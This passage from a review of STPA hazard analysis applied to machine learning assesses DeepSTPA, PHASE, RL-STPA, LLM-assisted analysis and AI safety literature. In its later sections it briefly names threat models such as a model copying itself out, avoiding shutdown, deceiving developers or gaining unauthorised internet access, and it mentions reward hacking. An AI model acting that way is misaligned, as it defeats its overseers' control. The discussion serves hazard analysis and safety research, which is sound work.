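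The part of DeepSTPA that covers network layers is therefore mostly a list of design faults described in STPA's terms. The list could still help someone review a network, as an FMEA of its parts would. STPA lets analysts look inside a controller when they can identify smaller controllers within it. A system in which one trained module decides which others to run would be a more promising case for this than a stack of layers.

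Qi and colleagues conclude that DeepSTPA is more effective than STPA, on the basis of a table in which they rated both methods themselves.

| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of cause | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine learning model |
| Life-cycle phases | Operation | Development, operation |
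| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Difficulty | Low | High |

For the STPA side of the comparison, they used another team's analysis of an emergency brake, which modeled the brake as only sensors, a controller and an actuator. They acknowledge that a diagram with more boxes will produce more entries, and their table does not show whether the extra entries were correct or useful. They also write that the original STPA cannot identify unsafe control actions in development without the added loops. This is true of the diagram they chose, but three months earlier Jatho and colleagues had found a mismatched objective using the Handbook's four steps and one additional controller.

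### Process-oriented hazard analysis

Rismani and colleagues' method, Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), covers the development process but not the network layers. It was published in October 2024 and has since been revised. The analyst draws separate boundaries around data preparation, model building and product use, and makes a control diagram for each. The guideline recommends starting with two to six hazards and a diagram of three or four controllers and controlled processes.

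They developed PHASE on the text-to-image product and two medical systems. The first medical system, under development in the Netherlands, uses linear regression to warn doctors when a premature baby may be developing sepsis. The second, under development in Canada, uses reinforcement learning to adjust insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. The lead author carried out the analyses. For the sepsis system, she relied on a preliminary meeting with the developers and a published paper. For the insulin system, she met two researchers every month for eight months.

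The most useful idea from these cases is that the same software can have different roles in a control structure. The sepsis warning is feedback if doctors are free to ignore it, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the software is in effect a controller, and a false alarm means an unnecessary blood test for the baby. An audit of the model's accuracy would give the same result in both hospitals, whereas analysts drawing the control structure would have to ask which arrangement was in place.

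The insulin agent is clearly a controller, because it sets doses with no person in between. PHASE treats it as one box with a dose as its control action, which would also be the natural way to draw the braking agent. The guideline keeps the four types of unsafe control action but considers duration only for continuous actions, such as running an insulin pump, and not for one-time actions such as choosing a dataset. This is closer to the Handbook than Jatho's or Qi's approach, and it probably misses little as long as the analyst considers wrong amounts under the second type.

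PHASE also adds a kind of loss scenario in which a model's capabilities change, for example through retraining or wider use, and the safeguards do not keep up. The explosion at the Moerdijk chemical plant, which followed an untested change of catalyst, suggests that this also happens outside AI, although Rismani and colleagues call it unique to AI. The scenario still deserves a prompt in the guideline, because the problem will arise far more often with a model that its developers retrain every few weeks than in a chemical plant.

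The evidence for PHASE is limited. Students on a graduate course tried the guideline, and the team used their feedback to improve it. Rismani and colleagues report benefits, such as being able to trace a harm back to whoever could have prevented it, based on reflecting on their own three cases. Nobody has compared analysts who used PHASE with analysts who had only the Handbook. The revised paper is also inconsistent about how much STPA needed to change. Rismani and colleagues call for "targeted adaptations" in the abstract but write in the conclusion that STPA's concepts and steps "apply readily".

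### RL-STPA

In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to reinforcement learning by replacing the control structure with a list of the mission's subtasks, because they considered a trained agent too opaque to divide into control elements. They then looked for loss scenarios by disturbing the agent's surroundings in simulation and recording when it failed.

Their test case is a delivery drone in a forest. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and trained one agent for all of it over 20 million time steps. The published results cover obstacle avoidance. With a single tree in the way, the agent succeeded every time in still air and in a light breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate was 95 per cent in a wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55 per cent at 9 metres per second, and 40 per cent at 18 metres per second.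 With a cluster of three trees, its success rate was 90 per cent even without wind.

Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds of up to 4.5 metres per second, around obstacles like those it had trained on, but their own analysis does not support this. The first hazard they list is the drone coming closer to an obstacle than the minimum separation of 0.25 metres, and this happened even with one tree and no wind. They counted those flights as successes because the drone did not crash. The plotted tests also had only 20 flights each, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 14 per cent.

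The unsafe control actions are less informative than in an ordinary STPA because the "control action" is the whole subtask. One of them is that the agent does not avoid obstacles strongly enough. The team adapted this from STPA's fourth type of unsafe control action by replacing duration with strength. They attribute most of the failures in wind to this unsafe action, but it describes what the drone did wrong without explaining why. They acknowledge that they can find correlations between conditions and failures but have a limited understanding of causes.

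They did find a plausible cause in development, which was that the agent had too little exposure to wind and other disturbances in training. They trained it further at each wind level, three million time steps at a time, and added a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. In effect, this is the development loop that Jatho and colleagues had drawn, with the developers as the controller and the test results as feedback. But the paper does not report how the retrained drone performed, nor does it compare RL-STPA with plain STPA or with an engineer deciding to test the drone in wind without a hazard analysis.

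Dropping the control structure also meant that none of the three subtasks includes a controller to enforce the wind limit of 4.5 metres per second, which is a safety constraint. That controller, whether a person or a program, has to measure the wind, keep the drone on the ground when it is too strong, and decide what to do if it picks up during a flight.

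## How well STPA finds hazards compared with other methods

Researchers who adapted STPA to machine learning seldom tested whether it finds more real hazards than other methods do. Qi and colleagues rated DeepSTPA themselves, and Senczyszyn and colleagues did not compare RL-STPA with any other method. Most of the evidence therefore comes from conventional systems such as train doors and nuclear plants.

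*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) compares four ways to analyse the emergency brake. In FRAM, the functional resonance analysis method, the analyst lists a system's functions, notes how much each one varies in normal use, and looks for combinations in which small variations add up. For example, a slightly late radar reading and slightly worn brake pads might each be harmless, but together they could use up the car's safety margin.

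Sun, Li and Zio assessed the methods with the unified theory of acceptance and use of technology, a framework for explaining why people adopt a technology. It covers how useful people expect the technology to be, how much effort it takes, whether those around them favour it, and what support they have. The paper also discusses the advantages of each method and the possibility of combining them. The assessment could help a company pick a method that its engineers will use, but it gives little evidence of accuracy, because engineers can find a method useful and easy and still miss a hazard such as a broken-down car.

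### An experiment with 21 students

In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) measured what people produced with fault trees, FMEA and STPA. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Every system was analysed once with each method, so an easy system could not favour one method. The students knew embedded software but had little experience of safety analysis, and they did not know the hypotheses. They had two hours of training in each method, then two hours to write a list of safety requirements.

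| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall. Recall usually means the share of real hazards that a method finds, but here the total is every requirement the groups wrote down. The three averages add up to 100 per cent, which would be unlikely if a requirement found with two methods had counted once in the total and once for each method. The column in effect measures the length of each list, so a group could raise its score by writing more requirements, whether or not they were correct.

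The second column is a better measure because repetition doesn't raise the figures. STPA's lead over FMEA shrinks to seven percentage points in that column, and each average comes from only three group reports. The list of types also came partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which probably helped STPA a little.

STPA took longest, and the groups using it nearly ran out of time, so they might have written more requirements with another hour. They listed 36 per cent more requirements than the FMEA groups in 23 per cent more time, so STPA took slightly less time per requirement. The experiment is decent evidence that beginners write more requirements with STPA. It doesn't show whether they find more real hazards, because nobody had a list of the real hazards to check against.

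### Blind exercises at the US nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) came closer to having such a list. Thomas (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, describes seminars and workshops that 59 NRC staff attended. In the workshops, random groups of two to eight people applied STPA to two real systems from the nuclear industry. Professional teams had already reviewed both systems with standard methods and overlooked flaws that later led to real events. The NRC groups were told about the flaws only after they handed in their results.

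All the groups found real flaws, and groups of about four or more were the most consistent. Because the organisers hid the answers, this is much better evidence than a case study in which the analysts already know what went wrong.

The exercise is weaker as a comparison with other methods. The organisers chose systems whose flaws the standard methods had already missed, which biased the comparison towards STPA. No group used FMEA or fault trees, and new analysts might have found the flaws with either. Thomas does not count the flaws that the groups missed or the false ones they reported. The groups could also ask an expert facilitator about the process. Thomas is not independent of the method, since he co-wrote the Handbook.

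A fair comparison would check whether STPA misses flaws that other methods had found. Analysts did something like this for the backup cooling of the refuelling pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. Using STPA, they could identify every hazard scenario in the plant's existing risk model, which had required several techniques. This result is encouraging, but less so if the analysts had studied the model first.

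### Counting unsafe control actions

Many studies report how many unsafe control actions they found, but a higher count does not necessarily mean a better analysis. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) shows how quickly the count grows. A small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, because each control action can be unsafe in four ways. The Handbook also has four kinds of loss scenario, so the 80 can become 320 scenarios.

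The number of control actions depends on how the analyst draws the diagram. If the emergency brake has one command, "brake", the analyst has four boxes to fill in. If the diagram has separate commands for weak, medium and strong braking, as the learned brake did, there are 12 boxes, even though the car and most of the dangers are the same. An analyst can lengthen the list further by splitting "a stationary car" into a car, a lorry and a motorcycle.

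The number of unsafe control actions also depends on the scope of the analysis. Jatho and colleagues listed 13 for the opioid score, but they did not analyse all seven control loops. Analysing the rest would have lengthened the list without improving the 13 they already had.

Longer lists of risks are also not reliably more accurate. In a human-factors experiment on three systems-based methods, participants did their analyses on two separate occasions. Participants listed the most risks with STPA, but accuracy and stability were weak to moderate for all three methods, with no significant difference between them.

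Counting the entries for each controller can still reveal a gap in an analysis. In Zimmermann's openpilot analysis, for example, the module that runs the road-reading network has no entries.

### Four tests of an analysis

A hazard analysis is more useful if it finds hazards before anyone knows about them. One could test this for a machine learning system by giving a team only the documents from before an accident and checking whether the team's scenarios include what happened. None of the early machine learning studies did this, and the opioid team had already read the research that described its main finding.

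Agreement between independent teams is hard to interpret. Suppose two teams each find half of a system's hazards, independently of each other. Together they find three quarters of the hazards, but only a quarter appear on both lists, so they agree on a third of what they found. Low agreement would then be a reason to use both teams. Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, similarly found that individuals using another systems-based method did poorly, but that pooling their analyses significantly improved the results. Experts also judged some of the individuals' "false alarms" to be credible risks, which is a reason not to treat any expert list as complete.

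The opioid, face recognition, openpilot and text-to-image studies each had one team or one lead analyst, so none measured agreement between separate analyses. When Rismani and colleagues returned to the text-to-image case, they changed some of their links between hazards and losses. Two separate teams would presumably differ more.

A third test of a method is whether its findings led anyone to change the design. The most striking claim of such a change concerns the US missile defence system, which had already been through standard hazard analysis. According to slides by Kim on subsea uses of STPA, two people analysed the system for three months and found so many flaws that deployment was delayed by six months while engineers fixed them. This account is second-hand, but a six-month delay is a much better sign of useful findings than a long table of them.

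Of the early work, the four surveyed papers that derived a new architecture came closest to passing, though someone still has to agree to build those architectures. The opioid and face recognition teams could not change either product.

The last test, whether incidents fall afterwards, matters most and is the hardest to run. Suppose a fleet of vehicles averages four serious incidents a year and has two in the year after an STPA. Even if the underlying risk had not changed, the fleet would have two or fewer in about one year in four, so a single good year is weak evidence that the STPA helped. Researchers would need data from many similar fleets or many years, and learned components may change several times in that period. None of the early studies tracked incidents after the analysis.

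### Language models as analysts

When a team must consider 320 scenarios for a small system, a language model might help by writing them. Raeisdanaei and colleagues have engineers define the losses, hazards and control structure. Their software then gives GPT-4o a picture of the control structure and requests 50 unsafe control actions or scenarios at a time, and an engineer removes the bad ones. They report high accuracy, but their test case comes from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been public since 2018, so the worked example may have been in the model's training data.

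Two earlier evaluations cited in the paper found that about half of a model's output, or less, was correct. If half were correct, an engineer would have to read all 320 scenarios to discard the 160 wrong ones, which would take about 27 hours at five minutes each. The model saves writing time, but checking could easily take up most of the time an engineer spends on the analysis.

An expert can easily recognise some of the errors. *Using ChatGPT for STPA*, a set of slides from a 2024 MIT workshop, includes a list of hazards that ChatGPT produced for a satellite. One was that the onboard processing unit fails to carry out commands correctly, which is a component failure and a possible cause of a hazard rather than a hazard itself. The slides call the list "still very wrong". The output included a confident explanation of how it followed the STPA guidelines, which could mislead a beginner.

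Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and FRAM without human help. ChatGPT generally gave fuller answers and followed the requested format more closely. Neither model applied systems thinking or followed up on its own earlier outputs. Failing to follow up is a serious fault in STPA because each step depends on the one before. If the unsafe control actions don't refer back to the hazards, nobody can tell which loss a requirement is meant to prevent.

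Software can enforce some of those links. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, July 2026) describes a tool in which the model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure. Ordinary code then creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it can't skip a type.

They ran the tool with five models on an emergency brake, an infusion pump and a drone landing system. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. The tool has one slot for each pairing of a control action with one of STPA's four types of unsafe control action, so 183 entries require at least 45 control actions. A large part of the gap therefore probably comes from how much detail each model put into the control structure. These counts don't measure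 how many entries were correct. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

When the researchers repeated the runs for four of the models, each model's counts were fairly consistent, varying by 12 per cent or less in 11 of 12 cases. But the content can change even when the count is steady. In another experiment, they gave a pair of models different sets of written principles to follow and repeated each analysis three times. The counts were steadiest with the full set, varying by only 2.4 per cent, but the themes also differed most from run to run.

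Comparing the content of two analyses is difficult. The tool's first version matched entries by their identifiers and reported total disagreement whenever two models used different names for the same controller. A later version compared words, and adding a check based on meaning raised match rates by another 43 to 61 percentage points. Measurements of agreement between human teams would also depend heavily on how strictly entries are matched.

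Tetteh and colleagues also applied STPA to the tool itself. The controllers included the language model, the checking software and the engineer on call. The hazards included a call to the model that nobody logs, a report sent with unresolved errors, and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. From these they derived eight rules and tied each to a place in the code. For example, the tool will not email a report with unresolved errors unless an engineer records a reason. This is a good example of STPA leading to requirements that developers implemented, though the same people did the analysis.

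They then tested whether language models would arrive at the same eight rules by analysing the tool's description, using a prompt that already contained the rules. A pair of stronger models produced text matching all eight, and a weaker pair matched three. The models were not simply repeating the prompt, because the same prompt produced almost no matches when they analysed an emergency brake. But they did not have to discover the rules, so the result does not show that they can find unknown hazards.

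An earlier run had suggested that the models found more of the tool's own hazards when they had the full set of principles. When the researchers fixed the random settings and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. The weaker pair matched six of the eight rules with no principles in the prompt and three with the full set, though further repeats suggested that most of this difference was noise too. Tetteh and colleagues deserve credit for reporting this, because a single run of a language model can't show whether its results are repeatable.

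### Reading an STPA of a learned system

The NRC's staff will have to judge analyses that others submit, and they have said this is hard. The NRC's *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems* answered an internal request from December 2011 for a way to evaluate an applicant's analysis. Ten years later, according to Thomas, the staff still felt they lacked specific enough criteria for judging the results or the competence of the people who produce them. They also wanted unambiguous requirements that different reviewers can verify in the same way.

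A reader without such criteria can start with one serious loss and trace it to a requirement. Each step should fit the Handbook's definitions, and the scenario should explain the error with a cause that someone could investigate, such as too few night-time images in the training data.

The control structure should include whoever chose the data and the objective, and whoever can stop a release. The reader should also check that the analysis covers the current version of the network.

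The requirement at the end of an analysis should come with a test. A minimum pedestrian detection rate on unlit streets can be tested, and the reader can ask for the result. "The network must detect pedestrians adequately" is too vague to test, and the tool by Tetteh and colleagues automatically flags words like "adequate" and "timely" for this reason. The reader should also ask who took part, whether they included people who had trained or used the system, and what the developers changed afterwards. If the developers changed nothing, the reader should find out whether the design was already good or nobody acted on the analysis.

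## How far the method reached AI safety research

AI safety researchers study how to prevent harm from AI systems, including future systems that people might be unable to control. By 2022, two of the field's main overview papers cited Leveson. A few researchers recommended STPA, but very few used it, and the closest work to a hazard analysis of a frontier model used a different method.

### Citations of Leveson

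*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) set out research problems such as reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Reward hacking resembles the accidents that interested Leveson, because the software does what its objective specifies and the result is still bad. But Dobbe (*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, 2022) cites the paper as an example of work that focuses on the technical parts of an AI system and neglects how people use it.

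Dobbe's counterexample is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust its predictions to meet a fairness measure, but police officers still decide whom to arrest. If officers make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already over-police, those arrests can become training data for the next model, creating a loop that changing the model alone would not break.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) cites Leveson's 2012 book, one of more than 200 references, for the claim that engineers make about three quarters of the choices that matter most for safety early in a project. The figure comes from a 1984 report for the US Department of Defense on buying aircraft. It is a reasonable argument for thinking about safety early, but weak evidence about how neural networks fail.

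The same paper gives a reason to doubt that STPA would work on machine learning. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that software safety methods will not work for machine learning, just as safety methods for electromechanical equipment did not carry over to software. Leveson's own case for STAMP is that the electromechanical methods did not carry over. The prediction about software methods clearly applies to reading through code for errors, since a network's weights cannot be read that way. It is less convincing for STPA's first three steps, which do not depend on how a controller reaches its decisions.

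One of the paper's four research areas is called "systemic safety", which is easily confused with system safety, the engineering field that Leveson works in. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term to mean applying machine learning to reduce dangers around AI systems, for example by detecting cyberattacks or helping political leaders make better decisions.

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) drew on Leveson's work in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They adapted a control structure from her book, adopted her view that safety emerges from a whole system of people and machines, and quoted her description of safety culture as "the most important to fix if we want to prevent future accidents". Three of their 68 references are to her work, including a workshop presentation called "Introduction to STAMP".

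"X-Risk Analysis for AI Research" uses the systems theory behind STAMP to judge whether research reduces existential risk, rather than to analyse a particular system. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. The paper argues that, because accidents have many indirect causes, requiring every project to reduce a risk directly is too simple. Its questionnaire for researchers, the "x-risk sheet", therefore has one question about direct effects and another about "diffuse" ones. A researcher who builds a better anomaly detector, a program that flags unusual inputs or behaviour, could answer the second question by saying that fewer false alarms will keep operators alert.

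In an STPA, that researcher would have to say who receives the alarm, what that person can do about it, and which loss follows if they do nothing. One unsafe control action might be that the operator does not disconnect a model that is copying itself to an outside server. The loss scenario might be that the operator ignored the alarm because the last forty were false. On the x-risk sheet, the researcher can write "reduces alarm fatigue" without giving any of these details.

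Some of the vocabulary also changed meaning in AI safety research. Hendrycks and Mazeika define a hazard as "a source of danger with the potential to harm" and cite Leveson's book as one of two sources, but Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system. An AI model's tendency to deceive people is a hazard by their definition, while a hazard by hers might be that a model still has access to a company's servers after its operators have tried to remove it. A team can turn the second hazard into a constraint and assign someone to enforce it.

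They also recommend counting "nines of reliability". If an event succeeds with probability *p*, the number of nines is

*k* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*)

so 99.9 per cent gives three nines and 99.99 per cent gives four. This sits awkwardly beside Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety. The radar filter in the earlier brake example could follow its specification 99.9999 per cent of the time, which is six nines, and still discard almost every broken-down car. The measure makes more sense if "success" means that no catastrophe happens, but then someone has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has never occurred.

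### Dobbe's seven lessons

Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology who later co-wrote *From Silos to Systems*, gave the fullest introduction to Leveson's ideas for people working on AI in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook on AI Governance*. The chapter takes seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book and applies each to AI.

| Leveson's lesson | Dobbe's application |
|---|---|
| High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety | An analysis of crime prediction should include the police practices that produce the data |
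| Accidents involve the whole system, and a chain of events cannot describe them adequately | After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, investigators should ask which constraints were missing as well as what the driver did |
| Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk | Training can make a bad output less likely but cannot rule it out, so the system needs safeguards outside the model |
| Operator error is a product of the operator's environment | Uber's poor oversight of its test drivers contributed to a fatal crash in 2018 |
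| Reliable software is not necessarily safe | A hazard analysis should cover cloud services and outside suppliers |
| Systems drift towards higher risk | Organisations need audits, accident investigations and ways to report problems |
| Blame is the enemy of safety | Staff must be able to share bad news without fear |

Dobbe recommends STPA under the fifth lesson, as a way to derive requirements for the software and the institutions around it, but does not carry out an analysis. The chapter comes closest when it discusses the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system to help decide whom to investigate and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud.

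Dobbe judges the Dutch system by the four requirements for a controller that PHASE also uses: a goal, actions, information and a model of the process. The system could act, since its scores informed decisions about families. But it used illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and did not account for how a false accusation would affect a household.

An analyst could continue by identifying an unsafe control action, such as an official demanding repayment from a family that has not committed fraud. The analyst could then set a requirement, such as that officials suspend collection until an independent person has heard the family's appeal. Dobbe does name legal protection and due process as missing safeguards. The example shows that STAMP's terms can describe such a disaster, but it can't show that an analyst would have predicted it, because the outcome was already known.

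Dobbe writes that it would be naive to think people could apply the lessons straightforwardly to AI. The chapter also describes large language models as "unsafe by design", because they are so flexible that developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for them. That judgement covers a whole class of technology, whereas an STPA would have to start with a particular product, such as a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and the people who can change or withdraw it.

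### OpenAI's hazard analysis

The ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference, brought STPA closer to AI safety researchers. Two of the early studies appeared there, the first paper on the opioid score and the interviews with practitioners by Rismani and colleagues. Neither study analyzed a frontier model.

In 2022, Khlaaf and colleagues at OpenAI published a hazard analysis of large language models that write code. Koessler and Schuett identify its method as preliminary hazard analysis (PHA) in *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023). In a PHA, a team lists hazards early in a project, usually in a table with their causes, effects and possible safeguards, and rates how severe and how likely each one is. The team does not have to draw a control structure or work through each controller's commands, as it would in STPA.

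Suppose a model suggests code that encrypts passwords badly. In a PHA, the hazard might be "insecure code", the cause might be insecure examples in the training data, and the effect might be stolen passwords. The team might rate the severity as high and the likelihood as moderate, and propose a security scan.

In an STPA, the team would ask who can keep the bad code out of the finished program. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion, and a reviewer approves or blocks the change. An unsafe control action would be the reviewer approving weak encryption in a program that stores passwords. This might happen because nothing marks the lines as machine-written and the reviewer assumes a trusted colleague wrote them. The team would then require generated code to be labeled, which someone filling in the PHA table would probably not think of.

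A PHA is quicker, though, and its ratings help a team decide what to fix first. It was a sensible place to start for a new kind of product with many possible uses.

Khlaaf apparently came to favour a broader approach. Koessler and Schuett cite a 2023 work by Khlaaf, along with Dobbe's chapter, for the argument that STPA suits AI better than other techniques do because AI's risks are technically and socially complex.

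### Advice to AGI companies

Koessler and Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, reviewed ten risk assessment techniques for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They define AGI as AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide variety of cognitive tasks. They graded the techniques as "strongly recommended", "recommended" or "encouraged". STPA received the lowest grade, "encouraged", along with checklists and cross-impact analysis, a forecasting technique.

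They think STPA could help a company work out how to stay in control of an increasingly dangerous model, but is probably less useful for aligning the model, which means giving it the right goals. They also point out that STPA takes a long time to learn and apply, and that experts still dispute whether it improves on established techniques. They advise beginning with bow tie analysis and using STPA to expand on complex issues.

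A bow tie diagram has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. The analyst draws safeguards between the causes and the event to prevent it, and between the event and its consequences to limit the damage. In one of Koessler and Schuett's examples, the event is a model copying itself during training. Requiring several people to authorise access is a safeguard on the left, and a program that searches for copies is one on the right.

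This advice is practical for a company that has never done a hazard analysis, but as Koessler and Schuett themselves point out, bow tie analysis ignores interactions between causes and between safeguards. For example, two safeguards that rely on the same engineer noticing an alert look like separate barriers in the diagram. A team that uses bow tie analysis to decide which issues are complex enough for STPA may therefore miss the ones that need STPA most.

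Koessler and Schuett sketch an STPA for a company about to train a more capable model. The system includes the model, the hardware and software used to train it, and the people involved. The loss is the model escaping human control, and the hazards include the model avoiding shutdown, copying itself or gaining internet access. Engineers, managers and automated mechanisms are the controllers, and tests of the model during training provide the feedback.

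The sketch stops before the third step produces a complete unsafe control action. It includes only the suggestion that failures to respond might happen because the model deceives or manipulates people. The loss is also closer to a hazard in the Handbook's sense, since a model outside human control is a system state that could lead to deaths or other losses.

Another of their examples suits STPA better. Over many conversations, a researcher comes to believe that a model is conscious and secretly gives it internet access to "liberate" it. The unsafe control action is granting internet access to a model the company has not cleared for it, and the cause is the researcher's changed belief about what the model is. One possible requirement is that no single person can grant the access. An analyst could have written this analysis in 2023 without knowing anything about the model's weights.

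Koessler and Schuett list established techniques that others had already tried on AI. The list includes FMEA, HAZOP, fault trees and OpenAI's PHA, but not STPA, although the opioid study had been public for more than six months. They were looking for this kind of work, but either did not find the study or did not think it relevant.

### Who recommends STAMP

A small group of people recommends STAMP for AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) cites five works that call it useful. Smart co-wrote two, the text-to-image study and the interview study, and Dobbe wrote or co-wrote another two. Jatho led the fifth, and both Jatho and Kroll worked on the interview study. Such overlap is normal when a few people bring a method into a new field, but it means the five endorsements are not independent.

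### Reception since 2025

System safety reached a much larger audience in January 2025 through the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of nearly 300 pages by 96 experts. The report describes system safety as the use of engineering and management methods to find and control hazards throughout a system's life. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) welcomed this but noted that the idea appears at the start of the section on reducing risks and is missing from the executive summary, the part busy officials are most likely to read.

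Dobbe wrote the response in early February, before a summit on AI in Paris. Dobbe mainly objects that the report treats safety largely as a technical property of models, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms. This criticism is open to some dispute, because the report also discusses competitive pressure and the gap between what companies and governments know. Endorsing system safety also falls short of doing an STPA, because a company could adopt the general approach without examining any control actions.

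Four months later, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* took that further step. It links the method to safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. According to the paper, a developer cannot be very confident in such an argument without systematically searching for hazards, because nobody would know what the argument had left out. Critics doubt that AI companies will produce convincing safety cases, because it is hard to secure a model and to rule out that it is scheming against its developers. The paper responds that the loss scenarios identified with STPA would still improve an ordinary risk assessment.

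Kroll and colleagues, writing in July 2026, draw six lessons from disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. They believe AI developers have not learned these lessons, which include that organisations suppress bad news and that safe components do not guarantee a safe system. They call applying system safety methods to AI a promising line of research and describe STAMP at some length.

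Kroll and colleagues also address an old objection to adding controls. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex systems produce accidents as part of their normal behaviour, and an extra safeguard makes a system more complex. Leveson's answer, which they accept, is that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. If a company adds a second program to watch a language model for signs of deception without working out who reads its alerts, the two teams involved may each leave them to the other.

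Kroll and colleagues are much more critical of the other researchers who cite Leveson. They reject discussion of existential risk from hypothetical future AI, the concern that led Hendrycks and Mazeika to her work. They also criticise a 2021 work by Hendrycks and colleagues, apparently *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, for assuming that AI is too new for traditional safety concepts. This criticism is only partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues warned against relying "exclusively" on older engineering practices and recommended learning from the organisations that run nuclear plants and aircraft carriers.

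The disagreement may have hurt both sides. Researchers worried about losing control of AI had a problem that suits a theory of control, but most people with practical experience of using STPA on machine learning were studying harms that had already happened.

Even STAMP's supporters have not settled whether its usefulness carries over to AI systems. Kroll and colleagues raise this question and also ask whether STAMP's techniques must change for systems that learn from examples. Among the early teams, Jatho's and Qi's had changed the method, while Rismani's had left it mostly as it was.

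## Why the method was seldom applied to frontier models

### What practitioners said in 2022

In the summer of 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies what they thought of STPA. The practitioners worked on assessing and reducing the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and only two were engineers. They had assessed systems including language models and text-to-image models.

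The interviewer explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then discussed it for ten minutes. One interview ran out of time for STPA, so the findings about it come from less than five hours of conversation. None of the interviewees had expertise in safety engineering.

They liked how structured the method was. Several approved of starting with stakeholders and losses, and of having four set categories of unsafe control action. One manager thought drawing a control structure would keep the list of possible problems from growing without limit.

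Practitioners asked how STPA would work on systems with no defined application or with many, such as large language models and text-to-image models. An ethicist warned that control loops are poor substitutes for social relationships. A product manager said that companies would have to hire "an entirely new type of person" and change engineers' roles and incentives. FMEA seemed more familiar, and practitioners wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they would try it.

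These first impressions are better evidence of whether the method appeals to people than of whether it works. They are least informative about loss scenarios, the step that causes the most trouble with a trained network, because the interviewees had no time to comment on it properly.

Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic approached 37 people for *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) and spoke to eight, who worked on complex systems or taught AI engineering. The researchers suspected that fear of liability made the subject sensitive, and two of the eight asked to see the questions in advance. Only one described a formal, tracked process for analysing hazards at their company. Another had designed a new method and tried it at a company, which valued the thinking but found the method too complicated for the team's schedule.

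A consultant in the same study said that a client had struggled to train and support its staff in STPA. That remark is the closest either set of interviews comes to evidence from an attempt to introduce the method.

### Losses without a defined use

The interviewees' question about undefined applications affects STPA from its first step, identifying losses. For an emergency brake, two losses were enough. A general-purpose model may help one person with a tax return and another with a chemistry problem, and each use has its own losses. Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* describes a loss as anything that would make a stakeholder angry. This definition helps with a single product, but almost anyone could be a stakeholder in a general-purpose model. An analyst could write "people come to harm" to cover every case, but could not derive a specific hazard from it.

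Supporters of the method reply that the analyst has chosen the wrong system. Snover wrote the essay after attending a workshop on STAMP at MIT. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), where Snover is a fellow, the essay argues that AI is a component of a system and that people should build safe systems around it. Bloomfield and Rushby make a similar case without relying on STPA. They object to a shift in attention from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

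Rismani and colleagues applied this reply when they developed PHASE, their version of STPA for AI. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for a text-to-image platform, because nobody could tell whether a given hazard was controllable within it. They narrowed the boundary to making and sharing one storyboard. The filmmaker could then control the hazard of spreading false content by choosing the prompts and deciding whether to publish.

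This answer works well for a hospital or a film studio, but less well for the company that trained the model. That company may supply the model to thousands of businesses, and it has to decide whether to release it before it knows what they will build. Some losses also involve no product, for example if a thief steals the weights and runs a private copy.

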